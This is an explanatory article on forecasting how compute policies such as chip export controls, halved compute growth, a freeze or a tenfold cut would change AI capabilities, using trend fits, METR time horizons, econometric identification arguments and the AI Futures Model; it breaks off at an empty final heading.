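# Forecasting how limits on computing power would change AI capabilities

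## Why a trend line cannot say what a compute policy would do

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models on specialised chips, and each generation of leading models has tended to need more of them. This makes the computing power used for AI, or "compute", an obvious target for policy. Governments restrict chip exports, some laws apply once a training run exceeds a set number of operations, and several proposals for slowing AI down would cap the compute that developers may use. A war could also cut the supply of chips. Researchers try to forecast what AI systems would be able to do under conditions like these. They measure compute either by operations performed (FLOP, for floating-point operations) or by chips available.

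Take one question of this kind. How capable will a country's best AI model be in two years if another government halves its chip imports? The usual forecasting tool is a trend fit: plot a measure of capability against the calendar, draw the curve that fits best, and extend it. In its simplest form,

capability = a + b × time.

One such measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models. In the group's data of 1 September 2026, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, scores 139.7. Kimi K3, from July 2026, scores 157.3, the highest of any Chinese model in the data. A straight line through those two points rises by about 12 points a year and reaches 181 in July 2028. That forecast stays the same whether the United States halves or doubles China's chip imports tomorrow, because the date is the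 equation's only input.

The baseline is the forecast with no policy or shock. A policy-conditional forecast is the forecast if a government imposed a stated policy or a stated shock struck. The policy effect is the difference between the two. A trend fit gives the same number for both, so its policy effect is zero for every policy. It would be zero even if AI capabilities depended entirely on chips, so it is not evidence about the effect of export controls.

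Published trend fits are more careful than a line through two points, but they don't model a cut in compute either. Epoch AI fits its line to 13 models that each held the top score on release, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. All are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier, non-reasoning models. It reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. Epoch AI calculates the interval by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the scores and adding the scatter of past models around it. The interval therefore allows for noisy scores and for an unusually good or bad release, but not for a cut in compute.

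The change of slope in 2024 also shows that a trend fit can forecast poorly when the underlying process changes. Extending the non-reasoning line at its old pace gives a score of about 144 for June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

An ECI point means little on its own. Epoch AI uses item-response theory, a statistical method, to estimate the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. It then sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capability, explains. Forecasters also often use the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR of how long a task, in human working time, an AI can complete with a given success rate, usually 50%. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from METR's finding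 that the horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the ECI combines many benchmarks, but its scores don't refer to something people understand outside the test, as time horizons do. A trend line that plots either measure against the date alone leaves out compute.

### Seeing low compute and lowering it

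A forecaster might try to account for compute by asking how capable China's best model is in the worlds where chip imports turn out to be half the expected level. This is a different question from what a policy that halved imports would do, because the answer averages over all the reasons imports might be low. Perhaps investors lost faith in AI and orders fell, in which case capability would also be low, partly for reasons unrelated to chips. Or perhaps Chinese factories began to make excellent chips and nobody needed the imports, in which case capability might be above the baseline.

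A government considering an export control wants to know the effect of an intervention in which it lowers imports itself, while investor sentiment and the state of Chinese factories start out unchanged. Any later response by investors or factories counts as part of the policy's effect.

Economists have long dealt with this distinction. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, illustrates it with the demand for a good. How much people buy when only the price changes is a different quantity from how much they buy when other influences on demand change with it. The order of events does not establish cause either. If investors foresee future prices, investment changes first, and a test based on timing would indicate that investment causes the later prices, which Heckman calls "precisely the wrong conclusion". AI data could lead to the same mistake, since companies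 order chips partly because they expect better models.

### Two worlds with the same past

An invented example shows how little past trends can reveal about a compute policy's effect. In two imaginary worlds, AI compute doubles twice a year from 2022 to 2026, and the best model's score rises by 12 points a year, from 100 to 148. In the compute-driven world, each doubling of compute adds 6 points, and nothing else affects the score. In the time-driven world, researchers have good ideas at a steady pace whatever their hardware, which adds 12 points a year. At the end of 2026, a policy slows compute growth in both worlds to one doubling a year.

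| | Compute-driven world | Time-driven world |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, 2022 to 2026 | 100, 112, 124, 136, 148 | 100, 112, 124, 136, 148 |
| Trend fit's forecast for 2028 | 172 | 172 |
| Score in 2028 without the policy | 172 | 172 |
| Score in 2028 with the policy | 160 | 172 |
| Policy effect | −12 | 0 |

The trend line fits past scores perfectly and gets the baseline right in both worlds, but the policy halves progress in the compute-driven world and changes nothing in the time-driven one. A forecaster could not have told which world they were in by checking the line against past scores.

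The obvious repair is a compute model, a forecasting model with compute as an explicit input that the user can set to different values:

capability = a + b × (doublings of compute) + c × (years).

The data still cannot determine b and c separately, because the number of doublings is always twice the number of years. Every pair of values with 2b + c = 12 fits without error, including b = 6 with c = 0 (the compute-driven world), b = 0 with c = 12 (the time-driven world), and any mixture of the two, such as b = 3 with c = 6. With the policy in place, the forecast for 2028 is 172 − 2b, which can be anything from 160 to 172. Ten more years of data on the same path would not narrow that range. Econometricians call this the identification problem. In Heckman's account, many models are consistent with the same data until the analyst adds restrictions from outside the data.

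Real data are uncomfortably close to the toy example. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research and development compute from 2018 to 2025 and compared it with the time horizons of its models. On a logarithmic scale, both form roughly straight lines with nearly the same slope.

Comparing models released at the same time but trained with different amounts of compute can separate the two worlds. On 23 July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), all trained with the same methods on the same body of text. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so the largest model took about 50 times as much compute as the smallest. From smallest to largest, the models score 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0 on Epoch AI's index. Their release date can't explain the gap of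 nearly 14 points between the smallest and the largest, because it was the same for both.

The gap is about 2.4 points per doubling of compute, but this figure is uncertain. The step from 8 to 70 billion parameters gives about 3.2 points per doubling, while the step from 70 to 405 billion gives only 1.4, and the 90% interval for the smallest model alone runs from 104 to 121. Whitfill and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for time horizons, adding Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. They also found that gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. One explanation they offer is that Meta did not train its larger models on more text, which a developer using compute efficiently would have done.

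A comparison like this holds methods at their July 2024 level, so it can estimate b but cannot show whether the methods of 2025 and 2026 would have arrived as quickly with less compute. Some of the effect the equation assigns to time may therefore be an effect of compute. Forecasters usually have to make an assumption about this. Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress in methods depends on the compute available for experiments and that research staff are not the constraint. That may be right, but as Heckman warned, an assumption only just strong enough to settle a question of this kind cannot be tested with the data it is used to interpret.

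### The argument in economics

The economist Jacob Marschak explained how to forecast the effect of an untried policy in a 1953 chapter, "Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction", which Heckman retells. If a government has used a policy before, and the analyst can adjust for whatever else has changed, the analyst can forecast its effect from what happened last time. Marschak's example was a tax on a good that had never been taxed, so there was no earlier result to use. But a tax raises the price buyers pay, and data on past price changes can show how buyers and sellers respond. The analyst adds the tax to those relationships and solves for the new price and quantity.

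The forecast needs both a relationship that still holds under the policy and a way to express the policy as a change in something that has already varied. In AI forecasting, compute plays the role of the price. Even if a freeze has no precedent, past differences in compute between models and between companies can help predict its effects, provided the freeze works by changing compute. Marschak also had to assume straight-line relationships, since past prices might not cover the range that a tax would produce. Forecasts of deep compute cuts carry the same risk, probably a greater one, because the industry's total compute has so far only risen.

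Forecasters often don't need to estimate the whole model. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, uses the name "Marschak's Maxim" for the idea that an analyst needs only the combination of quantities required to answer the policy question. In the toy equation, the policy effect is b times the doublings lost. Because a and c drop out, a forecaster could be quite wrong about why the baseline rises and still get the effect of the policy right.

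In the mid-1970s, economists trusted their models' policy simulations partly because the models forecast the next few quarters well. Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) argued that the features behind this success were "unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation". A model's coefficients were estimated from how people behaved under the old policy, and people change their behaviour when the policy changes. For example, the standard estimates of an investment tax credit's effect treated every tax change as permanent, but firms that know a credit is temporary hurry to invest before it ends. For a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one, Lucas put the effect at roughly 4.5 times the standard estimate.

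This objection applies to compute models as much as to trend fits. A company that expects a cap on training runs may assign its best engineers to get more out of each run, and a country that expects an export ban may stockpile chips. Either response changes the relationship that a forecaster measured beforehand. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Heckman calls the evidence that policy shifts changed the parameters of fitted macroeconomic models "at best mixed". Lucas himself thought that economists had some hope of forecasting how people respond to rules they know and understand, but little hope of forecasting how they respond to improvised measures. If the same is true of compute policy, the effects of a compute cap with a published schedule should be easier to forecast than those of an emergency order.

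### When a trend fit is enough

Many users of AI forecasts are not choosing a compute policy. If a hospital's security team wants to know what AI-assisted attacks it will face in 2028, a trend line may well give the best forecast. The same is true for a lawmaker considering a rule that would leave compute on its past trend, such as a duty to publish safety plans. Lucas made a similar concession about economics, writing that for short-term forecasting his conclusion was "of only occasional significance".

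Compute growth can depart from its past trend even without a policy, though. Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's spending projections, which imply that the company's compute growth will slow from about 2028. A baseline that ignores this slowdown could mislead even the hospital. Anyone choosing between compute policies needs a compute model or a substitute, such as expert judgement.

### Three links from a policy to a capability

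A forecast of what a compute policy would do has to connect the policy to compute, compute to capability, and compute to better methods.

An import control reduces the number of chips arriving each year but leaves the installed stock in place, so halving imports does not halve the growth rate of compute. Suppose a country in the compute-driven world imports all its chips, retires none, and starts with 100 units. If its compute quadruples every year, it imports 300 units in the first year and 1,200 in the second, bringing its stock to 1,600. If another government halves those imports to 150 and 600, the stock after two years is 850. The country loses about 0.9 of a doubling, or 5.5 points, compared with the 12 points lost when the growth rate of compute was halved.

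The gap between the two policies also widens with time. If imports are held at half their baseline level, the stock stays above half of its own baseline, so the loss is always less than one doubling, or six months of progress. If growth is halved, the country loses another doubling every year. People call both policies "halving compute". Real countries can also smuggle chips, rent them abroad or make their own, which reduces either policy's effect on compute and therefore on capability.

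**Compute to capability.** Training compute is the operations spent on training a model that its developer then uses or releases. How much capability a unit of it buys depends on software efficiency, which rises as methods improve. Multiplying the two gives effective compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' notation, C is training compute, A is the multiplier for better methods, and the time horizon Y depends on their product:

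Y = F(A × C).

They estimate that A has grown about 3.5-fold a year. If methods kept improving at that pace, a developer whose training compute stayed flat for a year would still end the year with 3.5 times the effective compute. The key number linking compute to time horizon is an elasticity, the percentage change in time horizon for each one percent increase in training compute with methods held fixed. Whitfill and colleagues use it to derive a rule relating growth in the horizon to growth in compute. Their measure of compute leaves out the compute used to run finished models, which a chip shortage would also reduce.

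Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* offers three explanations of where better algorithms come from. Some may be theoretical insights that developers can adopt at once. Others may work only at large scale, so developers can't use them until they have enough hardware. Still others may come from testing many candidates, which takes a lot of experiment compute, meaning compute spent trying out methods rather than training the final model. A compute limit would slow the second and third kinds of improvement but not the first. The essay leans towards compute as the main driver of better algorithms but calls that conclusion speculative.

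In the toy example, this link can double the policy's effect. In the mixed case, each doubling of compute adds 3 points and better methods add 6 points a year. If methods keep improving at the same pace, halving compute growth reduces the two-year gain by 6 points. If the pace of improvement depends entirely on experiment compute and halves along with its growth, the reduction is 12 points. A chip shortage would probably limit compute for both training and experiments. A legal cap on the size of training runs might not affect experiments, in which case the reduction would again be 6 points.

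## Slower growth in OpenAI's computing budget

Compute growth may slow even if no government limits it. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth would slow because larger purchases take longer to deliver. A company can rent up to about $30 million worth of chips from a cloud provider almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, and at around $3 billion the company needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years. At $300 billion, chipmakers would have to build new factories, which takes four to five years. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time, which is the wait between planning a new model and deploying it.

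Epoch AI doubts that investors would fund orders placed far enough ahead to offset longer lead times, because nobody knows how much revenue a thousandfold scale-up would bring in. Investors would rather fund one step, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next, so longer lead times make every round of investment take longer. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but lengthening lead times would delay that to around 2035.

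The size of this effect is uncertain. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and a government could pay for a crash programme. Epoch AI accepts that each tenfold increase might add only four months, though it still expects a slowdown. The slowdown might also take time to show in finished models, because it applies to a company's total compute, and a company can keep enlarging its training runs for a year or two by taking compute from other uses.

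Whitfill and colleagues estimated how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon. They cited the lead-time argument as a reason to expect a slowdown, but took the size of the slowdown from OpenAI's spending forecasts, which the news outlet The Information reported in September 2025.

### From compute growth to time horizon growth

Their model has two equations. In the first, Y = F(A × C), the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by software efficiency A. F is an unknown function, and they assume only that it is smooth.

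The second equation describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The left side is the speed at which software efficiency (A) rises, ∝ means "is proportional to", and E is experiment compute. The exponent λ (lambda) sets the return on experiments. Doubling experiment compute doubles the speed if λ is 1 and raises it by less if λ is below 1. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β, so a fixed amount of experiment compute produces smaller and smaller percentage gains as A rises. Whitfill and colleagues borrow this equation from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to model research in a whole economy.

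If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, the growth of A settles at a steady rate too. Suppose A grew so fast that A^β outran E^λ. The ratio between them would fall, and the growth of A would fall with it. If A grew too slowly, the ratio would rise and A would speed up. The two balance when

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale, so halving it doubles the doubling time. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, at the recent pace of compute growth, A closes half of any gap to this balance within months, and they ignore the adjustment period. That is reasonable for a gradual slowdown. After a sudden cut, however, methods would keep improving at close to the old pace for a while, so the model would overstate the early losses.

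The first equation gives the growth of the time horizon:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).

The symbol γ (gamma) stands for the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of all research and development compute, which can be written R. In that case C and E both grow at the same rate as R, and

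growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R.

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Since λ and β are constants, γ must also have been constant. This makes F a power law, meaning that each 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by a fixed percentage. If the power law continues to hold, the time horizon's growth rate will stay proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth.

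In the toy equation with b for compute and c for time, this means setting c to zero. Whitfill and colleagues place the real world in the compute-driven column because of the second equation, in which experiment compute is the only input to research. Under that equation, better methods don't arrive just because time passes, and adding researchers, whether human or AI, makes no difference.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

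One part of the theory can be tested directly. If γ is constant, models that share the same methods but differ in training compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales, and the slope should be the same for different sets of methods. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which together cover about four orders of magnitude of training compute. They inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR does for its published figures.

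This gave Whitfill and colleagues 30 data points. They fitted a single slope to all of them, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope accounted for about 91% of the variation left after allowing for those starting levels (an R² of 0.906). To correct for Meta's use of the same text at every model size, they replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training loss, a measure of prediction error, with an efficient balance of model size and data. The R² rose to 0.949, and the slope gave an elasticity of about 0.454.

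At an elasticity of 0.454, using ten times the training compute with no change in methods makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. A developer would need about 4.6 times the training compute to double the horizon this way.

Whitfill and colleagues call this evidence limited. It comes from two model families, the gains still level off slightly at the top, and any other theory with a constant elasticity would pass the same test. The evidence also does not show whether methods improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly.

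The predicted 50% reduction in horizon growth from halving compute growth depends on improvement in methods slowing in step with compute. If methods kept improving at the old pace, the reduction would be about 26% by the paper's own estimates. With an elasticity of 0.454, a horizon that doubles every seven months requires effective compute to grow nearly 14-fold a year. Better methods supply a factor of about 3.5, leaving a factor of about 3.9 for training compute. This split is rough, because the 95% confidence interval for the yearly improvement in methods runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

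METR's scale may also distort the elasticity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds, from results on 228 tasks, that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An elasticity measured as models progressed through the 2-to-30-minute range would be too high for longer tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of task length, so a power law could still hold there with a smaller elasticity.

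### Month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029

To make a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues need only one ratio from the past:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth.

As Marschak's Maxim suggests, they don't have to know γ, λ and β separately.

The estimate of OpenAI's past spending comes from the tax filings it made as a non-profit and from Epoch AI's data. Converting those dollars into operations took some guesswork about which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them. The forecast uses OpenAI's projections to 2030 and holds growth at its 2029–2030 rate after that. It also assumes that the number of operations per dollar keeps improving as it has since 2018. On this path, the slowdown starts in about 2028.

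AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2029 if compute kept growing at its old rate, but in 2033 on OpenAI's projected path. The slower growth delays one-week tasks at 50% reliability by two years and one-month tasks at 80% reliability by seven. Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative and built a web app that projects time horizons for any other compute path.

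Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after growth slows. If growth halves in January 2028, a milestone due in 2027 is unaffected. One due in January 2029 arrives a year late, in January 2030, because the remaining year of progress takes two. One due in January 2031 arrives three years late, in January 2034, because the remaining three years take six. Requiring higher reliability also lengthens the delay. A model's 80% time horizon is always shorter than its 50% time horizon, so it reaches a length of one month at a later date, and more of its growth comes after the slowdown.

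OpenAI chose the slowdown in this forecast, so it isn't strictly an intervention. If the company plans to spend less because it expects disappointing results from larger models, its plan partly reflects a forecast about F. Capability would then fall short both because compute grew more slowly and because larger models gave disappointing results. Only the first reason would apply if a government slowed compute growth. The equation gives the effect of that kind of slowdown, provided its assumptions hold.

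### Researchers and diminishing returns

Whitfill and colleagues relaxed the assumption that research depends on compute alone by modeling progress in methods as a mix of experiment compute and human researchers. For OpenAI, Anson Ho and Whitfill had earlier estimated that researchers have about two-thirds of the weight in this mix. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If the company kept hiring at that pace while its compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

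The change is small because staff numbers have grown far more slowly than compute, and because compute also acts directly through training. The figure depends on how fast compute was growing beforehand. If compute had grown only as fast as the time horizon, as the paper's chart roughly shows for OpenAI, the same formula would give a cut of about 42%. If hiring slowed along with compute, which could happen because the same investors pay for both, the cut would be close to 50% again.

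Diminishing returns affect the delay much more. Whitfill and colleagues refitted the Llama and Qwen data with a curve that lets the elasticity fall as compute rises. The fit improved slightly, with an R² of 0.972, and the delay to one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. When returns diminish, each further gain in the horizon takes more compute than the last, so an already distant milestone moves further into the period of slower compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues therefore treat their main delay estimates as a lower bound if returns diminish and an upper bound if returns increase.

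The direction of the result is the same in both checks, but its size varies. Fitting a slightly curved line through 30 points, instead of a straight one, added five years to the estimate for one milestone, and those points come from models far smaller than any that would reach it.

### METR's measurements up to November 2026

The forecast began from data that ended in 2025, and METR has since measured much longer horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. It then fits a curve to each AI system's success rate against those times. The system's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The people attempting them are new to the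 task, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to two hours of work by a new contractor rather than an experienced employee.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports about 4.9 hours, based on METR's data file, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

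The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. When it updated its task suite in January, METR (2026) acknowledged that the new version still had relatively few tasks that were too hard for the latest models. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that the times humans need for the longest tasks also tend to be guessed instead of measured. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

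METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The updated suite includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models still do worse than people on work that calls for judgement and has no answer to check against.

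The doubling time is probably more reliable than the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the doubling time could also be off.

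### Halving compute growth from today's trend

This calculation from the new figures treats the reported work week as a 50% time horizon of 40 hours. If a working month is 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year, going from a week to a month takes 2.06 doublings. If compute growth halves on the day the best model has a 40-hour horizon, the doubling time rises from 3.6 months to 7.2 under Whitfill and colleagues' rule. The table also gives the result with the old doubling time of seven months for comparison.

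| Doubling time before the slowdown | Months to a one-month horizon, compute growth unchanged | Months to a one-month horizon, compute growth halved | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 7.4 | 14.8 | 7.4 |
| 7 months | 14.4 | 28.9 | 14.4 |

If researchers are included, horizon growth falls by 45%, and the wait on the current trend would be about 13.5 months instead of 14.8. If methods kept improving at their old pace, the wait would be about 10 months. The starting point adds at least as much uncertainty. If the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter or longer than 40 hours, the wait with compute growth unchanged could range from 3 to 12 months. Halving compute growth would double the wait in each case.

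Halving compute growth halves horizon growth on either trend, but on the faster trend it causes a shorter delay in reaching a given capability and a larger loss of capability at a given date. After one year on the 3.6-month trend, the horizon is about 400 hours with compute growth unchanged and about 127 hours with it halved, a ratio of 3.2. On the seven-month trend, the figures are 131 and 72 hours, a ratio of 1.8. Whether a slowdown is more effective on the faster trend therefore depends on whether the goal is to delay a given capability or to limit capability on a fixed date.

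### The forecast after one year

The baseline has already proved too slow. According to Cotra, the 2019–2025 trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, about half of what Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and still guessed only 24 hours. If the current doubling time holds, AI would reach one-month tasks around mid-2027 rather than in 2029.

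The forecast delay depends heavily on when month-long tasks come within reach, because OpenAI's projected slowdown begins only in about 2028. If they come within reach in 2027, the slowdown would come too late to delay them, and the four-year delay would disappear even if the equation were exactly right. Some longer tasks would still be delayed. On the current trend, a horizon of a full working year would be due around the middle of 2028, a few months into the slow period. How much this error matters to a decision-maker depends on whether they needed the date itself or the effect of the policy.

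The implications of 2026 for the link between compute and capability are less clear. Whitfill and colleagues derived a constant elasticity because the horizon and compute had both grown at constant rates, but the horizon's rate has now changed. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year. OpenAI's compute and time horizon used to grow at nearly the same rate, so its compute would also have to grow about tenfold a year for the old ratio to hold.

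Epoch AI's figure of 2.2-fold growth comes from OpenAI's spending between mid-2024 and mid-2025. If spending had continued to grow at that pace, operations per dollar would have to more than quadruple every year to make up the difference. Spending may have risen faster in 2026, and a proper comparison would need OpenAI's actual research and development compute for that year. Still, growth in total compute seems unlikely to explain the whole acceleration.

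Reasoning models are the most likely cause of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. How this changes the policy's effect depends on why these models improved so fast. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. If the gains came mainly from moving compute into this kind of training, they still depend on compute. The extra speed would fade once the move was complete, and slower compute growth would then have its full effect. If the gains came from an idea that needed little compute to find or use, then c in the toy equation is above zero, and halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by less than half.

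The evidence from 2026 can't distinguish between these explanations, because OpenAI's projected slowdown hasn't started. A fair test of the 50% prediction would need a developer whose compute growth slowed for external reasons while its competitors' growth did not.

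## A freeze on compute growth and a tenfold cut

Under the rule from Whitfill and colleagues, halving compute growth halves growth in the time horizon. If compute stopped growing, methods would keep improving, but more and more slowly, and the horizon's long-run growth rate would be zero. The rule leaves out AI systems that do research themselves, which could keep improving methods with the chips a company already has. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released a compute model that includes such systems. Members of the group have since used it to estimate what would happen if compute growth stopped or if a company lost nine-tenths of its research compute.

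### How the AI Futures Model works

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extrapolates METR's time horizon trend using effective compute instead of the date. Changes in compute, staffing or AI's contribution to research can therefore speed up or slow down the trend.

The model's inputs are a company's training compute, experiment compute and human staff over time. The model combines experiment compute, human and AI coding labour, and "research taste" (skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them) into research effort. Research effort raises software efficiency, and each further gain takes more effort than the last. Software efficiency and training compute give effective compute, which determines how much of the coding AI can do and how good its research taste is. Both feed back into research effort.

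A company reaches the Automated Coder milestone when AI can do all of its coding work. The original version places the milestone at the effective compute where the extended trend reaches a time horizon that the forecaster picks. Nobody knows which horizon is right, and the shape of the trend is also in doubt. The project's forecasters expect each doubling of the horizon to take less effective compute than the one before, since AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, got a date of 2029 with this assumption, and the date moved to 2034 when each doubling took the same amount of effective compute and nothing else changed. During 2026 the project added two other ways to place the milestone, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on the leading AI company's revenue.

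Two older models have a basic structure similar to that of the AI Futures Model. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published by Open Philanthropy, estimates how long AI would take to go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute. In Epoch AI's GATE model, AI also gradually takes over research tasks. Both models estimate the compute needed for full automation by comparison with the human brain, whereas the AI Futures Model uses the measured abilities of existing systems. Both also include AI's effect on hardware research, which the AI Futures Model leaves out. A user could impose a compute freeze in any of the three.

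### Stopping growth in 2027 or in 2029

One of the model's developers simulated the freeze with Kokotajlo's settings. Training and experiment compute stopped growing, while the human workforce kept growing. The last column of the table gives the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Compute growth stops | Automated Coder | From Automated Coder to superintelligence |
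|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |

Stopping compute growth in 2027 makes the remaining wait about four times as long, while stopping it in 2029 adds only a year. A freeze doesn't take away any chips, so research initially continues at the same speed, and the company loses only the compute it would have added later. The project expects experiment compute to grow about threefold a year at first and about twofold by 2030. If growth averages 2.5-fold a year, then at the start of 2030 a company whose compute was frozen at the start of 2027 would have about 6% of the compute it would otherwise have had, and one frozen at the start of 2029 would have about 40%.

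The developer also worked through a simplified version by hand to see where the fourfold slowdown comes from. Under the project's assumptions, ten times the experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort. Compute growth of two- to threefold a year therefore multiplies research effort by 1.3 to 1.55 a year, and growth in human staff multiplies it by a further 1.1 to 1.2. Compute thus accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort, and a freeze would leave the other 30%.

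Software progress would gradually slow to 30% of its old rate, averaging about half the old rate over the first dozen years. Training compute would stop growing at once. Each supplies roughly half of the growth in effective compute, so over those years effective compute would grow at about a quarter of its old rate, and the same progress would take about four times as long.

When the milestone is only 1.2 years away, software progress has little time to slow, so the company mainly loses the growth in training compute. That loss alone would roughly double the wait. In the model, the wait increases from 1.2 years to 2.2.

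The late freeze delays the Automated Coder by only one year but superintelligence by nearly four, because the compute shortfall keeps growing. The developer thinks the model slightly understates the slowdown after the Automated Coder, because AI would also speed up hardware research in a world without a freeze.

These dates depend on a baseline that the project has since changed. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A freeze in January 2027 would now begin about a year and a half before that date, so the 2029 case is the better guide to its effect, and a delay of one or two years looks more likely than nine. This estimate is rough because a new run would also change other settings. A government that saw the nine-year figure and spent a year or two preparing a freeze would get a much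 shorter delay.

### Counting compute after a sudden cut

A tenfold cut reduces what the company can spend from the first day, and this exposed a problem in how the models count effective compute. The AI Futures Model, the Full Takeoff Model and GATE all used the same formula:

Q = A × C.

Here Q is effective compute, A is software efficiency, and C is all the training compute the company has used so far. A policy that takes away chips reduces T, the training compute the company can use per year, so the modeller has to translate the cut in T into a change in C.

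Suppose a lab has spent 100 units of training compute and is spending another 100 a year, with software efficiency at 1, so its effective compute is 100. The government then limits the lab to 10 units a year. For simplicity, assume software efficiency triples over the next year with or without the cut.

If the modeller divides C by ten, effective compute falls from 100 to 10 overnight. This overstates the effect of the cut, because the lab still has its best model and can train it further and use it for research.

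If the modeller leaves the 100 units unchanged and adds only the new spending, C is 110 after a year and effective compute is 330. This understates the effect of the cut. Effective compute more than triples although the lab spent only 10 units, because the formula applies the new methods to training runs that finished before anyone had discovered them. In practice, a lab has to spend compute on training with a new method before its model improves.

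The revised formula applies software efficiency only to compute as the lab spends it:

dQ/dt = A × T.

The left side is the effective compute the lab adds per year. With the cut, the lab in the example adds about 18 units over the year and ends at 118. Without the cut, it adds about 182 and ends at 282.

The formula treats AI progress as one continuous training run, in which every gain builds on the last. Developers sometimes start from scratch, which would be much harder with a tenth of the compute. A tenfold cut would therefore probably slow progress somewhat more than the formula implies.

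### The slowdown factor

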